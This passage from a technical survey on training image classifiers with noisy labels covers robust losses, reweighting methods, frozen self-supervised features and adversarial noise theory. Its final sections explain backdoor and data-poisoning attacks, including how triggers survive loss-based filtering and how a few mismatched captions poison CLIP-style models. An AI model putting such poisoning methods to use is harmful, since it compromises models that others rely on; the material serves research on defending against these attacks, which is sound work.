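The last condition is demanding because it requires every picture to belong clearly to one class and the network to classify all of them with certainty. A blurred picture might show a bird with probability 0.6 and a cat with probability 0.4. If pair noise relabels 45% of birds as "cat" and 45% of cats as "deer", the picture is labeled "cat" with probability 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.49 and "bird" with probability 0.33. Mean absolute error is lowest when the network puts all its probability on the most frequent label, so the network would predict "cat". Under 50% symmetric noise, "bird" would remain the most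 frequent label.

For clear pictures, exactly symmetric and approximately symmetric losses also behave differently under pair noise. The table shows the probability of "cat" that minimises each loss for a picture that certainly shows a cat.

| Loss | Symmetric noise, 50% | Pair noise, 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Generalised cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| Mean absolute error | 1 | 1 |

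Noise that varies between pictures is less of a problem if the errors still spread evenly over the wrong classes. Ghosh and colleagues show that, with ten classes and no picture's noise rate above 50%, a network trained on such noise has a clean risk at most 2.25 times the best possible. The theorems don't cover the dark cats that labellers call "dog" 70% of the time, and mean absolute error on those pictures is lowest when the network predicts "dog".

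### What does training actually reach?

All these theorems describe the classifier with the lowest risk on unlimited data. On a finite training set, memorisation lowers a robust loss just as it lowers a corrected loss. Under 50% symmetric noise, a network that classifies every training picture correctly and with certainty has a mean absolute error of 1.0 against the recorded labels, while one that memorises those labels has an error of 0.

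Mean absolute error often works anyway because gradient descent rarely gets that far. Ou and Zhang tracked the margins of correctly and wrongly labelled examples on CIFAR-10 and found that the correct ones improved faster. As the network applied what it had learned to the mislabelled pictures, their margins fell, and the factor p then reduced their weights to almost nothing. Cross-entropy gives these examples more weight. With human labelling errors, the average weight of a correct label was 1.32 times that of a wrong one under mean absolute error, but only 0.53 times under cross-entropy. Compared with training on clean labels, accuracy fell by 10 points under mean absolute error and 29 points under cross-entropy.

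This protection is temporary, because the weights of well-fitted correct examples shrink under mean absolute error too. When Ou and Zhang trained networks on MNIST for long enough at a constant learning rate, those using mean absolute error memorised the wrong labels despite the loss's guarantee. Networks trained with cross-entropy, which has no such guarantee, could avoid memorising them if the learning rate was raised or lowered enough. Even a robust loss therefore needs a suitable training schedule, and early stopping can still help.

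### ANTIDOTE

ANTIDOTE, the loss from *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*, reduces the weights of suspicious examples more directly. It chooses the weights and the network together:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \min_{Q:\; D(Q \Vert P) \le \delta} \;\; \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[\ell_\theta\big]$$

P gives every training example the same weight, and Q is a reweighted version of P. The divergence D measures how far Q departs from P, and the budget δ is the largest divergence allowed. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, dropping a share r of the examples and weighting the rest equally requires a budget of at least log(1/(1 − r)), which is about 0.69 when r is one half.

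Solving the inner problem gives example i in a batch of B the weight

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(-\ell_i/\lambda)}{\frac{1}{B}\sum_{j} \exp(-\ell_j/\lambda)}$$

where the program adjusts λ during training to keep to the budget. If ℓ is cross-entropy, the numerator equals p^(1/λ), the same factor as in generalised cross-entropy with q = 1/λ. But dividing by the batch average keeps the average weight at 1, so an untrained network doesn't start slowly. With λ = 1 and a batch in which half of the recorded labels have a probability of 0.9 and half 0.1, the weights are 1.8 and 0.2.

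The accompanying theorem says that, on unlimited data, every solution predicts the correct class of practically every picture with certainty. It covers both worked examples, and the wrong labels may even depend on the picture. In return, it makes these assumptions:

- Every picture has one definite class, and the network can represent the perfect classifier.
- The noise rate r is the same for every picture, and the correct label is more likely than any particular wrong one.
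- The budget δ matches r exactly.

Under 45% pair noise, for example, the correct classifier has zero loss once Q drops the 45% of examples with wrong labels. For a classifier that calls every cat "deer", Q would have to drop the 55% of cats labelled "cat" instead of the 45% labelled "deer". That raises the total to 46%, which is more than Q is allowed to drop. The margin is narrow, though, and a network that memorises a finite training set has zero loss without Q dropping any examples.

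The table shows percentage test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after the last epoch, averaged over three runs. The third loss adds two symmetric losses: cross-entropy divided by its sum over all labels, and reverse cross-entropy, which is a multiple of mean absolute error.

| | No noise | Symmetric 40% | Symmetric 60% | Symmetric 80% | Asymmetric 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 90.5 | 58.5 | 39.2 | 19.0 | 75.3 |
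| Generalised cross-entropy | 89.4 | 82.2 | 68.4 | 25.8 | 74.0 |
| Normalised + reverse cross-entropy | 91.0 | 85.1 | 79.2 | 55.3 | 79.4 |
| ANTIDOTE | 91.9 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 60.7 | 84.6 |

Generalised cross-entropy gains 24 points over cross-entropy at 40% symmetric noise and nothing at 40% asymmetric noise, as the theory suggests. ANTIDOTE does better on both, although this asymmetric noise is much easier than 45% pair noise. ANTIDOTE is also only slightly slower than cross-entropy, taking 3 minutes 52 seconds for 120 epochs compared with 3 minutes 36 seconds.

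ANTIDOTE's lead is small on human labeling errors. On CIFAR-100N, it scored 62.2%, ε-softmax combined with mean absolute error scored 61.8%, and cross-entropy scored 55.5%. Adding techniques such as a second network and semi-supervised learning raised ANTIDOTE to 72.3%, just above DivideMix at 71.1%, so these additions mattered more than the choice between the two newest losses. Users also have to tune δ, and the best value generally differs from the one implied by the true noise rate.

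### Conformal margins

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Margin Risk Minimization*, keep the existing loss and add a term to it. Their margin M is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability among the other labels. In each batch, the program finds a threshold τ̂ below which roughly a share α of the margins fall, and computes

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = \ell + \beta \cdot \big(-M\big)\cdot \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-(M - \hat\tau)/t\big)}$$

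averaged over the batch. The last factor is a soft filter, t controls how soft it is, and β sets the strength of the term. The added term rewards larger margins, mainly on examples that already have large ones.

With t = 1, the setting in all the experiments on more than two classes, the filter is very soft. If τ̂ is −0.3, a correctly labelled cat with a margin of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.69, and a mislabelled one with a margin of −0.5 still gets 0.45. The original loss also still fits both labels. In a test on CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, once training had settled, more than 78% of the examples with weights below 0.5 had wrong labels.

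Shi and colleagues prove a bound, for arbitrary label noise, on the gap between the added term's value on noisy data and a corresponding clean risk, restricted to examples with large margins. The bound grows with the distance between the noisy and clean label distributions, with α and with t, and more data doesn't remove these terms. Since margins only range from −1 to 1, the bound guarantees very little when t = 1. The method is called "conformal" because it borrows its way of setting the threshold from a technique that produces sets of likely classes with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one, but the trained network has no such guarantee.

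The gains are modest but consistent. With 20% artificial noise on three image datasets, adding the extra term to four losses raised accuracy by 1.6 points on average. Accuracy rose from 65.2% to 66.3% with cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, and from 55.7% to 59.1% with generalised cross-entropy on Food-101, a collection of food photographs. Shi and colleagues chose α using validation data and found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 worked well throughout, even when α didn't match the noise rate.

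## Is it better to learn the features without the labels?

Sample selection, loss correction and robust losses all let the recorded labels shape the feature extractor and then try to limit the damage. A developer can instead keep the labels away from the extractor:

1. Train the extractor on the images alone, then freeze it.
2. Run every training image through it and store the features.
3. Fit a small head, usually linear, to these features and the noisy labels with ordinary cross-entropy.

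If the features are learned without labels, wrong labels can't affect them, although faulty or poisoned images still can. A small classification head, such as the 1,290-parameter one in the Co-teaching network, also has little capacity to memorise the 22,500 wrong labels that 45% pair noise adds to CIFAR-10.

### Features from pictures alone

Step 1 is self-supervised learning, in which the program makes its own training targets out of the inputs. Contrastive learning is a common form of it. SimCLR, for example, makes two altered copies, or views, of each picture by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. Training pulls the features of two views of one picture together and pushes the features of different pictures apart. Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating Why Contrastive Learning Benefits Robustness against Label Noise*, analyse a simple loss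 of this kind:

$$\mathcal{C}(f) = -2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)^{\top} f(x^{+})\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\big(f(x)^{\top} f(x^{-})\big)^2\big]$$

Here x and x⁺ are views of the same picture, and x⁻ is an independent view, usually of another picture. If the extractor gives every view the same features, the loss can't fall below −1. If it sorts the views into ten groups of equal size and gives each group a direction perpendicular to the others, the loss can reach −10.

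The loss doesn't use class labels, but the groups tend to follow the classes. A close crop of one tabby looks much like a close crop of another, so similar views link the cat pictures to one another. Few views could come from either a cat or a truck, so few links join those two classes.

Even meaningless targets can produce useful features. Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, gave each CIFAR-10 image a fixed vector of random numbers and trained a network to predict it. A linear classifier on the resulting features reached 57% accuracy, compared with 38% on the features of an untrained network. This is probably because the images were randomly altered in each epoch while their targets stayed the same, so the network had to learn to predict the same vector for every version of an image.

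### How much can noisy labels reveal?

The head still has to learn from the wrong labels. Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, measure how much these labels reveal about a picture's correct class. Their relative signal strength compares the lead of the most likely class over each rival j under noisy labels with the same lead under clean labels, and takes the smallest ratio:

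$$\mathcal{M}(x) = \min_{j}\; \frac{\max_i \tilde p_i(x) - \tilde p_j(x)}{\max_i p_i(x) - p_j(x)}$$

A ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite. In the paper's example with three classes, the clean probabilities are 0, 1 and 0, and the noisy ones are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The second class leads the first by 0.3 under noisy labels and by 1 under clean ones, a ratio of 0.3. Its ratio against the third class is 0.5. The relative signal strength is the smaller ratio, 0.3. If the most likely noisy label is wrong, the strength is zero.

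| Picture and type of noise | Most likely recorded label | Runner-up | Relative signal strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat, 45% pair noise | cat, 0.55 | deer, 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Clear cat, 50% symmetric noise | cat, 0.50 | any other, 0.056 | 0.44 |
| Dark cat that labellers call "dog" 70% of the time | dog, 0.70 | cat, 0.30 | 0 |
| Blurred picture (bird 0.6, cat 0.4), 45% pair noise | cat, 0.49 | bird, 0.33 | 0 |
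| Same blurred picture, 50% symmetric noise | bird, 0.32 | cat, 0.23 | 0.44 |

Symmetric noise shrinks every lead by the same factor, so even blurred pictures keep a strength of 0.44. Under pair noise, however, a picture that could show a bird or a cat keeps "bird" as its most likely label only if the probability that it shows a bird is above about 0.85.

Zhu and colleagues prove that this difference is general. The only kind of noise that never changes the best classifier, whatever the dataset, is noise that spreads errors evenly over the wrong classes, though its rate may vary between pictures. If every picture clearly belongs to one class, the correct label only has to be the most likely one for every picture for the best classifier to stay the same. The pair noise in the worked example meets this condition.

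### Two bounds that nearly meet

Suppose that at least a share 1 − ε of all pictures have a strength above κ, and that n noisy examples are available. Excess error is the amount by which a classifier's error rate exceeds that of the Bayes classifier, the best possible one. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee an average excess error below

$$\frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon + \frac{c}{\kappa\sqrt{n}}$$

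where K is the number of classes and c is a constant. The first term comes from pictures whose labels carry no information. Imagine a group of pictures that all carry the label "aeroplane", whatever they show. A method can only guess their correct classes, and with K classes it guesses wrong (K − 1)/K of the time. More data would not help.

The second term shrinks as data accumulate, but a weak signal magnifies it. Under 45% pair noise, calling a cat "deer" is one real error but adds only 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 expected mismatches with the noisy labels. A classifier within one percentage point of the best accuracy on noisy labels may therefore be ten points below the best true accuracy. Under 50% symmetric noise, that gap is at most 2.25 points. Making up for the weak signal takes as much extra data as inverting the transition matrix does in the worst case.

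Noise-ignorant training comes close to this limit. It picks, from a family of classifiers, the one that disagrees with the fewest recorded labels, as if they were all correct. Its average excess error is at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where V measures the family's capacity. The first terms of the two bounds differ only by a factor of (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 for ten classes.

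"Nearly optimal" here refers to the worst case among all problems with the same ε and κ, for methods that use no other information about the noise. Methods that use more information can beat this limit, as forward correction with the true noise matrix did on CIFAR-100 when 60% of each class was relabelled as the next. In that setting, the signal strength of a clear picture was zero, and noise-ignorant training could at best learn the wrong class.

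### Why a whole network is different

The upper bound doesn't justify ignoring the noise when training a whole deep network. The capacity V (the Natarajan dimension) is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every combination of two possible labels per input. A network that can fit any labels on its n training images has a V of at least n, so the square root is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous. The networks that memorised random labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were of this kind.

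The theorem also assumes that the family contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. A linear classifier on raw pixels has a small V but fails this assumption. On CIFAR-10 it scored 41.4% with clean labels and 39.4% with half the labels wrong, so it was robust to the noise but inaccurate in both cases. A linear head on good features is an attempt to keep V small while also meeting the assumption.

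Even then, the bound is too loose to guarantee anything on a dataset of this size. If V is about 1,280, the number of weights in the example head, the formula in the proof gives a bound of about 16 for 50% symmetric noise and 71 for 45% pair noise, and no error rate can exceed 1. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but the evidence for the recipe comes from experiments.

### Results on CIFAR

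Zhu and colleagues fitted linear heads to features from three extractors:

- DINOv2, a large vision model that Meta trained without labels on a huge outside collection of images
- a 50-layer network trained by contrastive learning on the CIFAR images themselves
- a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet with its labels, so only the noisy CIFAR labels are kept out of its features

They chose the head's settings by cross-validation on the noisy labels and used no clean ones. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

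| Input to the linear head | No noise | 50% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 41.4 | 39.4 | 26.7 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet features | 90.2 | 87.3 | 82.0 | 10.8 |
| Contrastive features from CIFAR | 92.5 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 10.1 |
| DINOv2 features | 99.3 | 99.1 | 95.5 | 10.1 |

All four collapse at 90% noise, where the correct label is no more common than any wrong one. Below that, accuracy depends mostly on the quality of the features. The contrastive network is the fairest to compare with earlier methods because it used no outside images. At 50% noise, it scored well above Co-teaching's 74.0% but below DivideMix's roughly 94.6%.

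The next table compares the recipe with leading methods on CIFAR-N, which contains human labelling errors. DivideMix, PLS and ProMix all combine sample selection with corrected or discarded labels.

| | CIFAR-10N, 9% | CIFAR-10N, 40% | CIFAR-100N, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 95.0 | 92.6 | 71.1 |
| PLS | 96.1 | 93.8 | 73.3 |
| ProMix | 97.7 | **96.3** | 73.8 |
| Linear head, ImageNet features | 89.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 |
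| Linear head, contrastive features from CIFAR | 91.8 | 87.8 | 58.0 |
| Linear head, DINOv2 features | **98.7** | 95.7 | **83.2** |

The recipe is competitive here only with DINOv2. DINOv2 leads by more than nine points on CIFAR-100N, probably more because of the outside images than because of any special tolerance of errors. With clean labels, the same head scored 92.9% on CIFAR-100, so the human errors still lowered its accuracy by almost ten points. The best combination with ANTIDOTE, published in 2025, reached 72.3% on CIFAR-100N, so better training methods had not closed the gap.

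Once the features are this good, the choice of loss matters little. With DINOv2 features, the robust sigmoid loss scored 96.7% on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, slightly above ProMix. On CIFAR-100N, mean absolute error, the sigmoid loss and early-learning regularisation all did slightly worse than plain cross-entropy.

Label errors that depend on the picture can still greatly reduce the head's accuracy. When Zhu and colleagues added such errors to CIFAR-10, the DINOv2 head scored 98.2% at a noise rate of 30%, 93.4% at 40% and 74.7% at 50%. The theory predicts this drop if a growing share of pictures are more likely to get a particular wrong label than the right one. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this share is at most 4% in the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N. They got this figure by comparing two heads on DINOv2 features, one trained on clean labels and one on noisy labels, so it depends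 on those features.

### Why contrastive features resist wrong labels

Zhu and colleagues' bounds apply to any features. Xue and colleagues explain what contrastive learning contributes. They assume that each class consists of sub-classes, such as breeds of cat, and that views closely resemble one another within a sub-class but rarely look alike across sub-classes.

Now stack the features of all training images into one large matrix. Xue and colleagues prove that the matrix has one large singular value for each sub-class and only small ones besides. The features therefore vary strongly along a few directions, which match the correct classes, and hardly at all along the others. A linear head that minimises squared error with a penalty β on large weights reproduces the labels along a direction with singular value s only to the extent

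$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \beta}$$

With β = 0.1, this is 91% for s = 1 and 9% for s = 0.1. To memorise a single mislabelled cat, the head has to separate it from the other cats, and it can do so only along the weak directions.

If sub-classes never look alike, the head predicts the correct class of every training image, including the mislabelled ones, as long as the share α of wrong labels satisfies

$$\alpha < \frac{1}{1 + r\,c} - O\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\delta}}{\beta}\right)$$

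Here r is the size of the largest sub-class divided by that of the smallest, and c is the largest share of any sub-class's wrong labels that go to one class. The last term shrinks as views within a sub-class become more alike (smaller δ). Leaving that term out, the limits for ten classes are these:

| | Pair noise (c = 1) | Symmetric noise (c = 1/9) |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-classes of equal size | 50% | 90% |
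| Largest sub-class twice as big as the smallest | 33% | 82% |

Both worked examples fall within the limits if all sub-classes are equally large. For 45% pair noise, the guarantee no longer holds once the largest sub-class is about 1.22 times the size of the smallest. CIFAR-10 has equal classes, but nobody balanced the sub-classes within them, such as breeds of cat.

### How small does the head have to be?

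A linear head can still memorise noisy labels if it has many features and few training images. In *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, Wang and Zhang (2026) trained heads on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using frozen features from networks trained on ImageNet with labels. One network, EfficientNet-B0, supplies 1,280 features, so its head has 12,810 parameters, more than two for every image. With default settings, 40% symmetric label noise reduced its accuracy from 88.8% to 49.0%.

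Wang and Zhang then gave the head only the directions in which the features varied most. Accuracy recovered to 85.0% with the top 60 directions. The first 40 contained about 99% of the differences between the class averages, so the remaining directions added little information about the classes but allowed the head to fit wrong labels. This agrees with the theory of Xue and colleagues, although Wang and Zhang's features came from supervised training.

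Penalizing large weights worked better than dropping directions. With a well-chosen penalty, a head using all 1,280 features scored 85.9%, even though it trained on only 4,000 images. Wang and Zhang used the other 1,000, with clean labels, to choose the penalty. Zhu and colleagues chose theirs with noisy labels, which is reasonable under symmetric noise but, as with early stopping, could mislead under pair noise.

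### Unfreezing the extractor

After fitting the head, developers often fine-tune the whole network to adapt its features to the task, but this also lets wrong labels affect the features. Zhu and colleagues tested this with a small version of DINOv2. Fine-tuning raised accuracy from 96.1% to 98.2% with clean CIFAR-10 labels, but reduced it from 91.1% to 67.4% with the noisiest human labels.

Contrastive pretraining delays this damage but doesn't prevent it. Xue and colleagues compared how strongly changes to the weights move the outputs in different directions in an untrained network and a pretrained one, using CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise. Pretraining had weakened the directions needed to fit individual labels, so memorisation took much longer. Ordinary training can therefore do well if it stops in time. *Contrastive Learning Improves Model Robustness Under Label Noise* (Ghosh and Lan,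 2021) reports that plain cross-entropy with a contrastive start could beat the leading semi-supervised method by more than 50% under high noise.

*Pre-Train To Gain* (Szczecina, Pellegrino and Fieguth, 2025) tested how much pretraining helps without any special method for noisy labels. They trained an 18-layer network with SimCLR on the noisy dataset's own images for 100 epochs, then trained all its layers on the noisy labels for ten epochs. The table gives test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise.

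| Starting point | No noise | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 83.3 | 73.0 | 59.5 | 27.3 |
| ImageNet weights | 89.4 | 81.9 | 74.0 | 33.7 |
| SimCLR on the CIFAR images | 88.6 | 82.8 | 77.5 | 57.2 |

The gain from SimCLR grew from 5 points without noise to 30 points at 80% noise. Gains were smaller when the label noise came from human errors, from 72.7% to 78.7% on the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N and from 43.9% to 47.6% on CIFAR-100N. The ten-epoch limit is itself a form of early stopping. When Szczecina and colleagues extended supervised training to 100 epochs, the networks that started from random weights quickly memorised the wrong labels.

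### Adding selection or regularisation

The delay before memorisation also gives other methods more time to separate correct labels from wrong ones. Xue and colleagues combined contrastive pretraining with early-learning regularisation and with Crust, which selects examples whose gradients lie close together. Crust is based on the idea that correctly labelled examples of a class push the network in more similar directions than wrongly labelled ones do. The table shows results in per cent for a 32-layer network and symmetric noise.

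| | CIFAR-10, 50% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, 50% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crust | 86.8 | 33.8 | 55.5 | 18.5 |
| Crust after pretraining | 87.6 | 77.9 | 58.3 | 34.8 |
| Early-learning regularisation | 87.7 | 69.5 | 52.5 | 23.4 |
| The same after pretraining | 89.1 | 77.7 | 55.6 | 35.9 |
| Ordinary training after pretraining | 82.8 | 72.0 | 56.1 | 36.7 |

Pretraining adds 1 to 3 points at 50% noise and 8 to 44 points at 80%. The gain is larger at 80% because, without pretraining, the network starts memorising before either method has learned enough from the correct labels. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, ordinary training after pretraining did best, so the extra methods no longer helped.

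Network size mattered more than any of these choices. With pretraining followed by mixup (training on blended images), replacing the 32-layer network with a 34-layer one that had 46 times as many parameters raised accuracy at 80% noise from 74.8% to 90.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.3% to 69.4% on CIFAR-100. Large networks memorise more easily, but they also learn better features from the images.

The combination also helps with real label errors. On a 50-class part of WebVision, pretraining raised the accuracy of early-learning regularisation from 76.3% to 79.5%. Szczecina and colleagues discuss Contrast to Divide, which adds pretraining to DivideMix so that its warm-up on the noisy labels starts with useful features.

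### When the features miss the distinction

Self-supervised training determines which differences the features ignore before anyone names the classes. SimCLR trains the extractor to give a picture and a recoloured copy similar features, so the features may lose differences in colour. That does little harm when the task is to tell cats from trucks, but colour is the main clue to whether fruit is ripe, and if the extractor has discarded it, no head trained on those features can recover it.

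Features learned from outside data work best when the new task resembles the one they were trained on. DINOv2 and ImageNet networks were trained on images of many everyday objects, and CIFAR's classes are also everyday objects, such as cats, cars and ships. If the outside data also contains the test images or close copies of them, the test score overstates how well the method would work on new images.

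Results were much weaker on a medical task. In *Beyond Small-Loss*, Li and Wang (2026) applied frozen DINOv2 features to ISIC2019, a collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions in eight classes. The balanced accuracy of a linear head, which is the average of its accuracy on each class, fell from 62.2% with clean labels to 40.9% with 40% symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, the same amount of noise lowered the accuracy of a linear head on DINOv2 features by less than a quarter of a percentage point.

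Even with clean labels, a linear head on these features couldn't separate the lesions well. A two-layer head did better (68.4%) but fell to 45.4% under the same noise. Class imbalance adds to the problem. The rarest class, a harmless growth called dermatofibroma, has 239 images. With 40% symmetric noise, about 143 of them keep their label, while roughly 1,430 images of other lesions receive it, so about ten of every eleven "dermatofibroma" labels are wrong. If each class is a single sub-class, Xue and colleagues' limit for this dataset is about 11% symmetric noise.

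Frozen features also make it harder to select correctly labelled examples by their loss. Li and Wang found that the loss distributions of correct and wrong labels overlapped by 53% to 61%. They attribute this partly to the small head, which can't spread the losses far apart. Co-teaching on these features failed on rare classes when 40% of labels were changed to a similar diagnosis. It never recognised three of the eight classes, although its overall accuracy was 68%.

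Li and Wang select examples by agreement instead. They train a linear head on all the labels and keep the images for which its prediction matches the recorded label. After a second round of the same filter, they train a two-layer head on the remaining images. Compared with ordinary training of a two-layer head, this raised balanced accuracy from 45.4% to 51.9% under 40% symmetric noise, and from 53.6% to 56.7% when labels were changed to similar diagnoses. Early-learning regularisation did better under symmetric noise (55.6%) but worse when labels were changed to similar diagnoses (53.3%).

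The evidence that agreement is a better signal than loss is mixed. When both rules kept the same number of images, selecting by loss gave cleaner labels. Under symmetric noise, 95.2% of the labels it kept were correct, compared with 82.2% for agreement, and under confusion between similar diagnoses the figures were 82.2% and 79.2%. But agreement requires no estimate of the noise rate and depends less on the type of noise. Neither rule can add a distinction that the features lack, and even the best result under noise was well below the 68.4% that a two-layer head reached with clean labels.

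## What changes when an adversary chooses the corruption?

With two classes and enough data, a learner can recover from random label flips at any rate below one half. As with symmetric losses, the classifier that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels on unlimited data is also the best one. On finite data, flipping each label with probability η shrinks the gaps between classifiers to 1 − 2η of their size, so the learner needs more examples to tell them apart. Diochnos gives a sufficient number. If the learner chooses from a finite list H that includes the perfect classifier, it reaches an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of examples m satisfies

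$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2 (1-2\eta)^2}\,\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

For a million candidate classifiers, a target of 5% error and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 14,000 examples when the labels are clean and 1.4 million when 45% of them are randomly flipped. Random flips therefore increase the amount of data needed, but the target can still be reached. An adversary who can replace whole examples can make the target unreachable by corrupting a far smaller share of the data.

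### A proof with two inputs

In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on how much malicious noise a learner can tolerate. In their model, a biased coin determines whether the adversary may replace each example, and if so, the adversary chooses both the new input and its label. If this happens with probability ε/(1 + ε) or more, no learner can guarantee an error below ε. For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

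Diochnos presents the proof with just two inputs, u and v, where u makes up 95% of the clean data and v the other 5%. Two labelling rules are possible. Both give u the label 1, but the first gives v the label 1 and the second gives it the label 0. A learner that gets v wrong has an error of at least 5%, so it misses the target. Whenever the coin allows it, the adversary hands over v with the wrong label. At a rate of 4.8%, the learner receives this mixture:

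| Example | If the first rule is true | If the second rule is true |
|---|---|---|
| u labelled 1 | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| v labelled 1 | 4.8% (honest) | 4.8% (planted) |
| v labelled 0 | 4.8% (planted) | 4.8% (honest) |

The two columns contain the same percentages, so nothing in the data distinguishes the rules. A learner that usually gets v right under the first rule must get it wrong equally often under the second. More examples only give a more precise estimate of the same mixture. Higher corruption rates don't help the learner either, because the adversary can use the extra chances to supply clean examples.

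A learner can tolerate less corruption when its target error is lower. To guarantee less than 1% error, it can tolerate a corruption rate of at most 0.99%. At a corruption rate of 10%, no learner can guarantee an error below 11.1%.

These are worst cases over all distributions, because a guarantee in this theory must hold however the inputs are distributed. A single artificial distribution is therefore enough to refute one. The theorem means that nobody can rule out the damage from 4.8% corruption without knowing more about the data, not that this much corruption ruins every real classifier. The red trucks of the earlier example, 1.6% of CIFAR-10, could be v, and a corruption rate of about 1.6% would then produce as many wrong labels as correct ones for them. But a network is also trained on trucks of other colours, and if it relies on shape more than colour, it may still classify the red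 ones correctly. The proof works only if both labelling rules remain possible regardless of the data on other inputs.

### Adversaries who can only change labels

The adversary is much weaker if it can change only the labels of randomly selected examples. In this model, called malicious classification noise, it may flip each selected label, and it can base the choice on everything that came before. Diochnos presents a theorem by Robert Sloan showing that the sample size sufficient for random flips is also sufficient here, for any noise rate below one half.

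The proof starts with an adversary that flips every label it is allowed to. This is ordinary random noise, and with enough data the perfect classifier disagrees with fewer labels than any bad classifier does. Each label the adversary instead leaves correct removes one disagreement for the perfect classifier and at most one for a bad classifier, so the perfect classifier still has fewer. Flipping every allowed label is therefore the worst the adversary can do to a learner that minimises disagreements.

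An adversary is far more dangerous when it can choose which labels to flip. Diochnos gives an example in which a budget slightly above ε/2 defeats the same learner. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, all equally likely, and the correct class depends only on the number of ones. The learner minimises disagreements, so it classifies each string by a majority vote among the training strings with the same number of ones. The adversary picks a few of these groups, together containing slightly more than a share ε of all strings, and flips a bare majority of the labels in each. The learner then misclassifies every string in those groups.

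For strings of 10,000 digits and a sufficiently large training set, flipping 3% of the labels this way forces an error of at least 5%. Flipping 3% at random would do no lasting harm, because the correct labels would keep their majority in every group. Similarly, if a classifier judged red trucks separately from other trucks, mislabeling 401 of the 800 pictures would reverse its answer for all red trucks, although only 0.8% of the training set would be wrong.

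### Selecting examples by loss

Co-teaching's filter works for random errors because they share no pattern. Backdoor examples do share one, since every poisoned image contains a trigger, such as a small patch, and carries the label of the attacker's target class.

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) applied nine attacks to CIFAR-10, poisoning 10% of the training images each time, and trained an ordinary network on the result. In every case, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones in the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell fastest for the attacks that succeeded most often.

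Liu and colleagues' analysis of early learning suggests why a backdoor is among the first things a network learns. Triggered images push the network in a shared direction, as correctly labelled images do, and a fixed patch is easier to recognise than a cat. The memorisation effect therefore helps the attacker, and early stopping and early-learning regularisation would probably preserve the backdoor.

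Co-teaching's filter could even concentrate the poison. If 10% of the images are poisoned and the program drops the 45% with the largest losses, all the poisoned images may pass. They would then make up 18% of the remaining data, or about 13 of the 70 examples each network keeps from a batch of 128. Exchanging examples doesn't help if both networks have learned the trigger, because each then computes a small loss for the poisoned images.

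Reversing the filter and dropping the examples with the smallest losses doesn't solve the problem either. Li and colleagues give two reasons:

- The fast fall is an average, so some poisoned images still have large losses and would remain. A few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned images.
- If training continues beyond about 20 epochs, many clean images also have small losses, and the filter would remove them too.

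Anti-Backdoor Learning widens the gap in training loss between poisoned and clean examples, isolates a small share of examples with suspiciously low loss, and then trains the network to unlearn the link between the trigger and the target class.

### Modelling the labels

Backdoors barely change the transition matrix, because it averages over all images of a class. Li and colleagues tested six attacks, and four succeeded almost every time with only 0.5% of CIFAR-10, or 250 images, poisoned. If an attacker took these images evenly from the nine non-target classes and relabelled them as the target, about 28 of the 5,000 images in each of those classes would carry a wrong label. The matrix entry for mislabelling each class as the target would then be about 0.006.

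Even a perfect estimate of that entry wouldn't help much. The error rate averages 0.6% across the class but is 100% for images with the trigger, so this is an extreme case of instance-dependent noise. Error-tolerant losses have the same weakness. The recorded label on triggered training images is always the target class, so mean absolute error on those images is lowest when the network predicts that class.

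In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. The network can then learn the trigger as a sign of that class, and after training, an attacker can add the trigger to an image from another class to try to get it classified as the target class. Since every label is correct, the true transition matrix is the identity matrix. Forward correction with this matrix is the same as ordinary training, and an expert who checked all the labels would find nothing to correct.

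### Poisoning features learned without class labels

Self-supervised learning protects the extractor from wrong labels, but an attacker can also poison the inputs. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed that a small amount of poisoned data is enough to attack image–text models like CLIP. They added mismatched image–caption pairs to Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3 million captioned images from the internet, and trained models on the result.

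The first type of attack was meant to make a model misclassify one particular image as one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, chosen in advance. The models classified images without further training, by finding the class description whose features were closest to those of the image. Three poisoned pairs caused the intended error in 40% of the trained models. On a collection of 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time.

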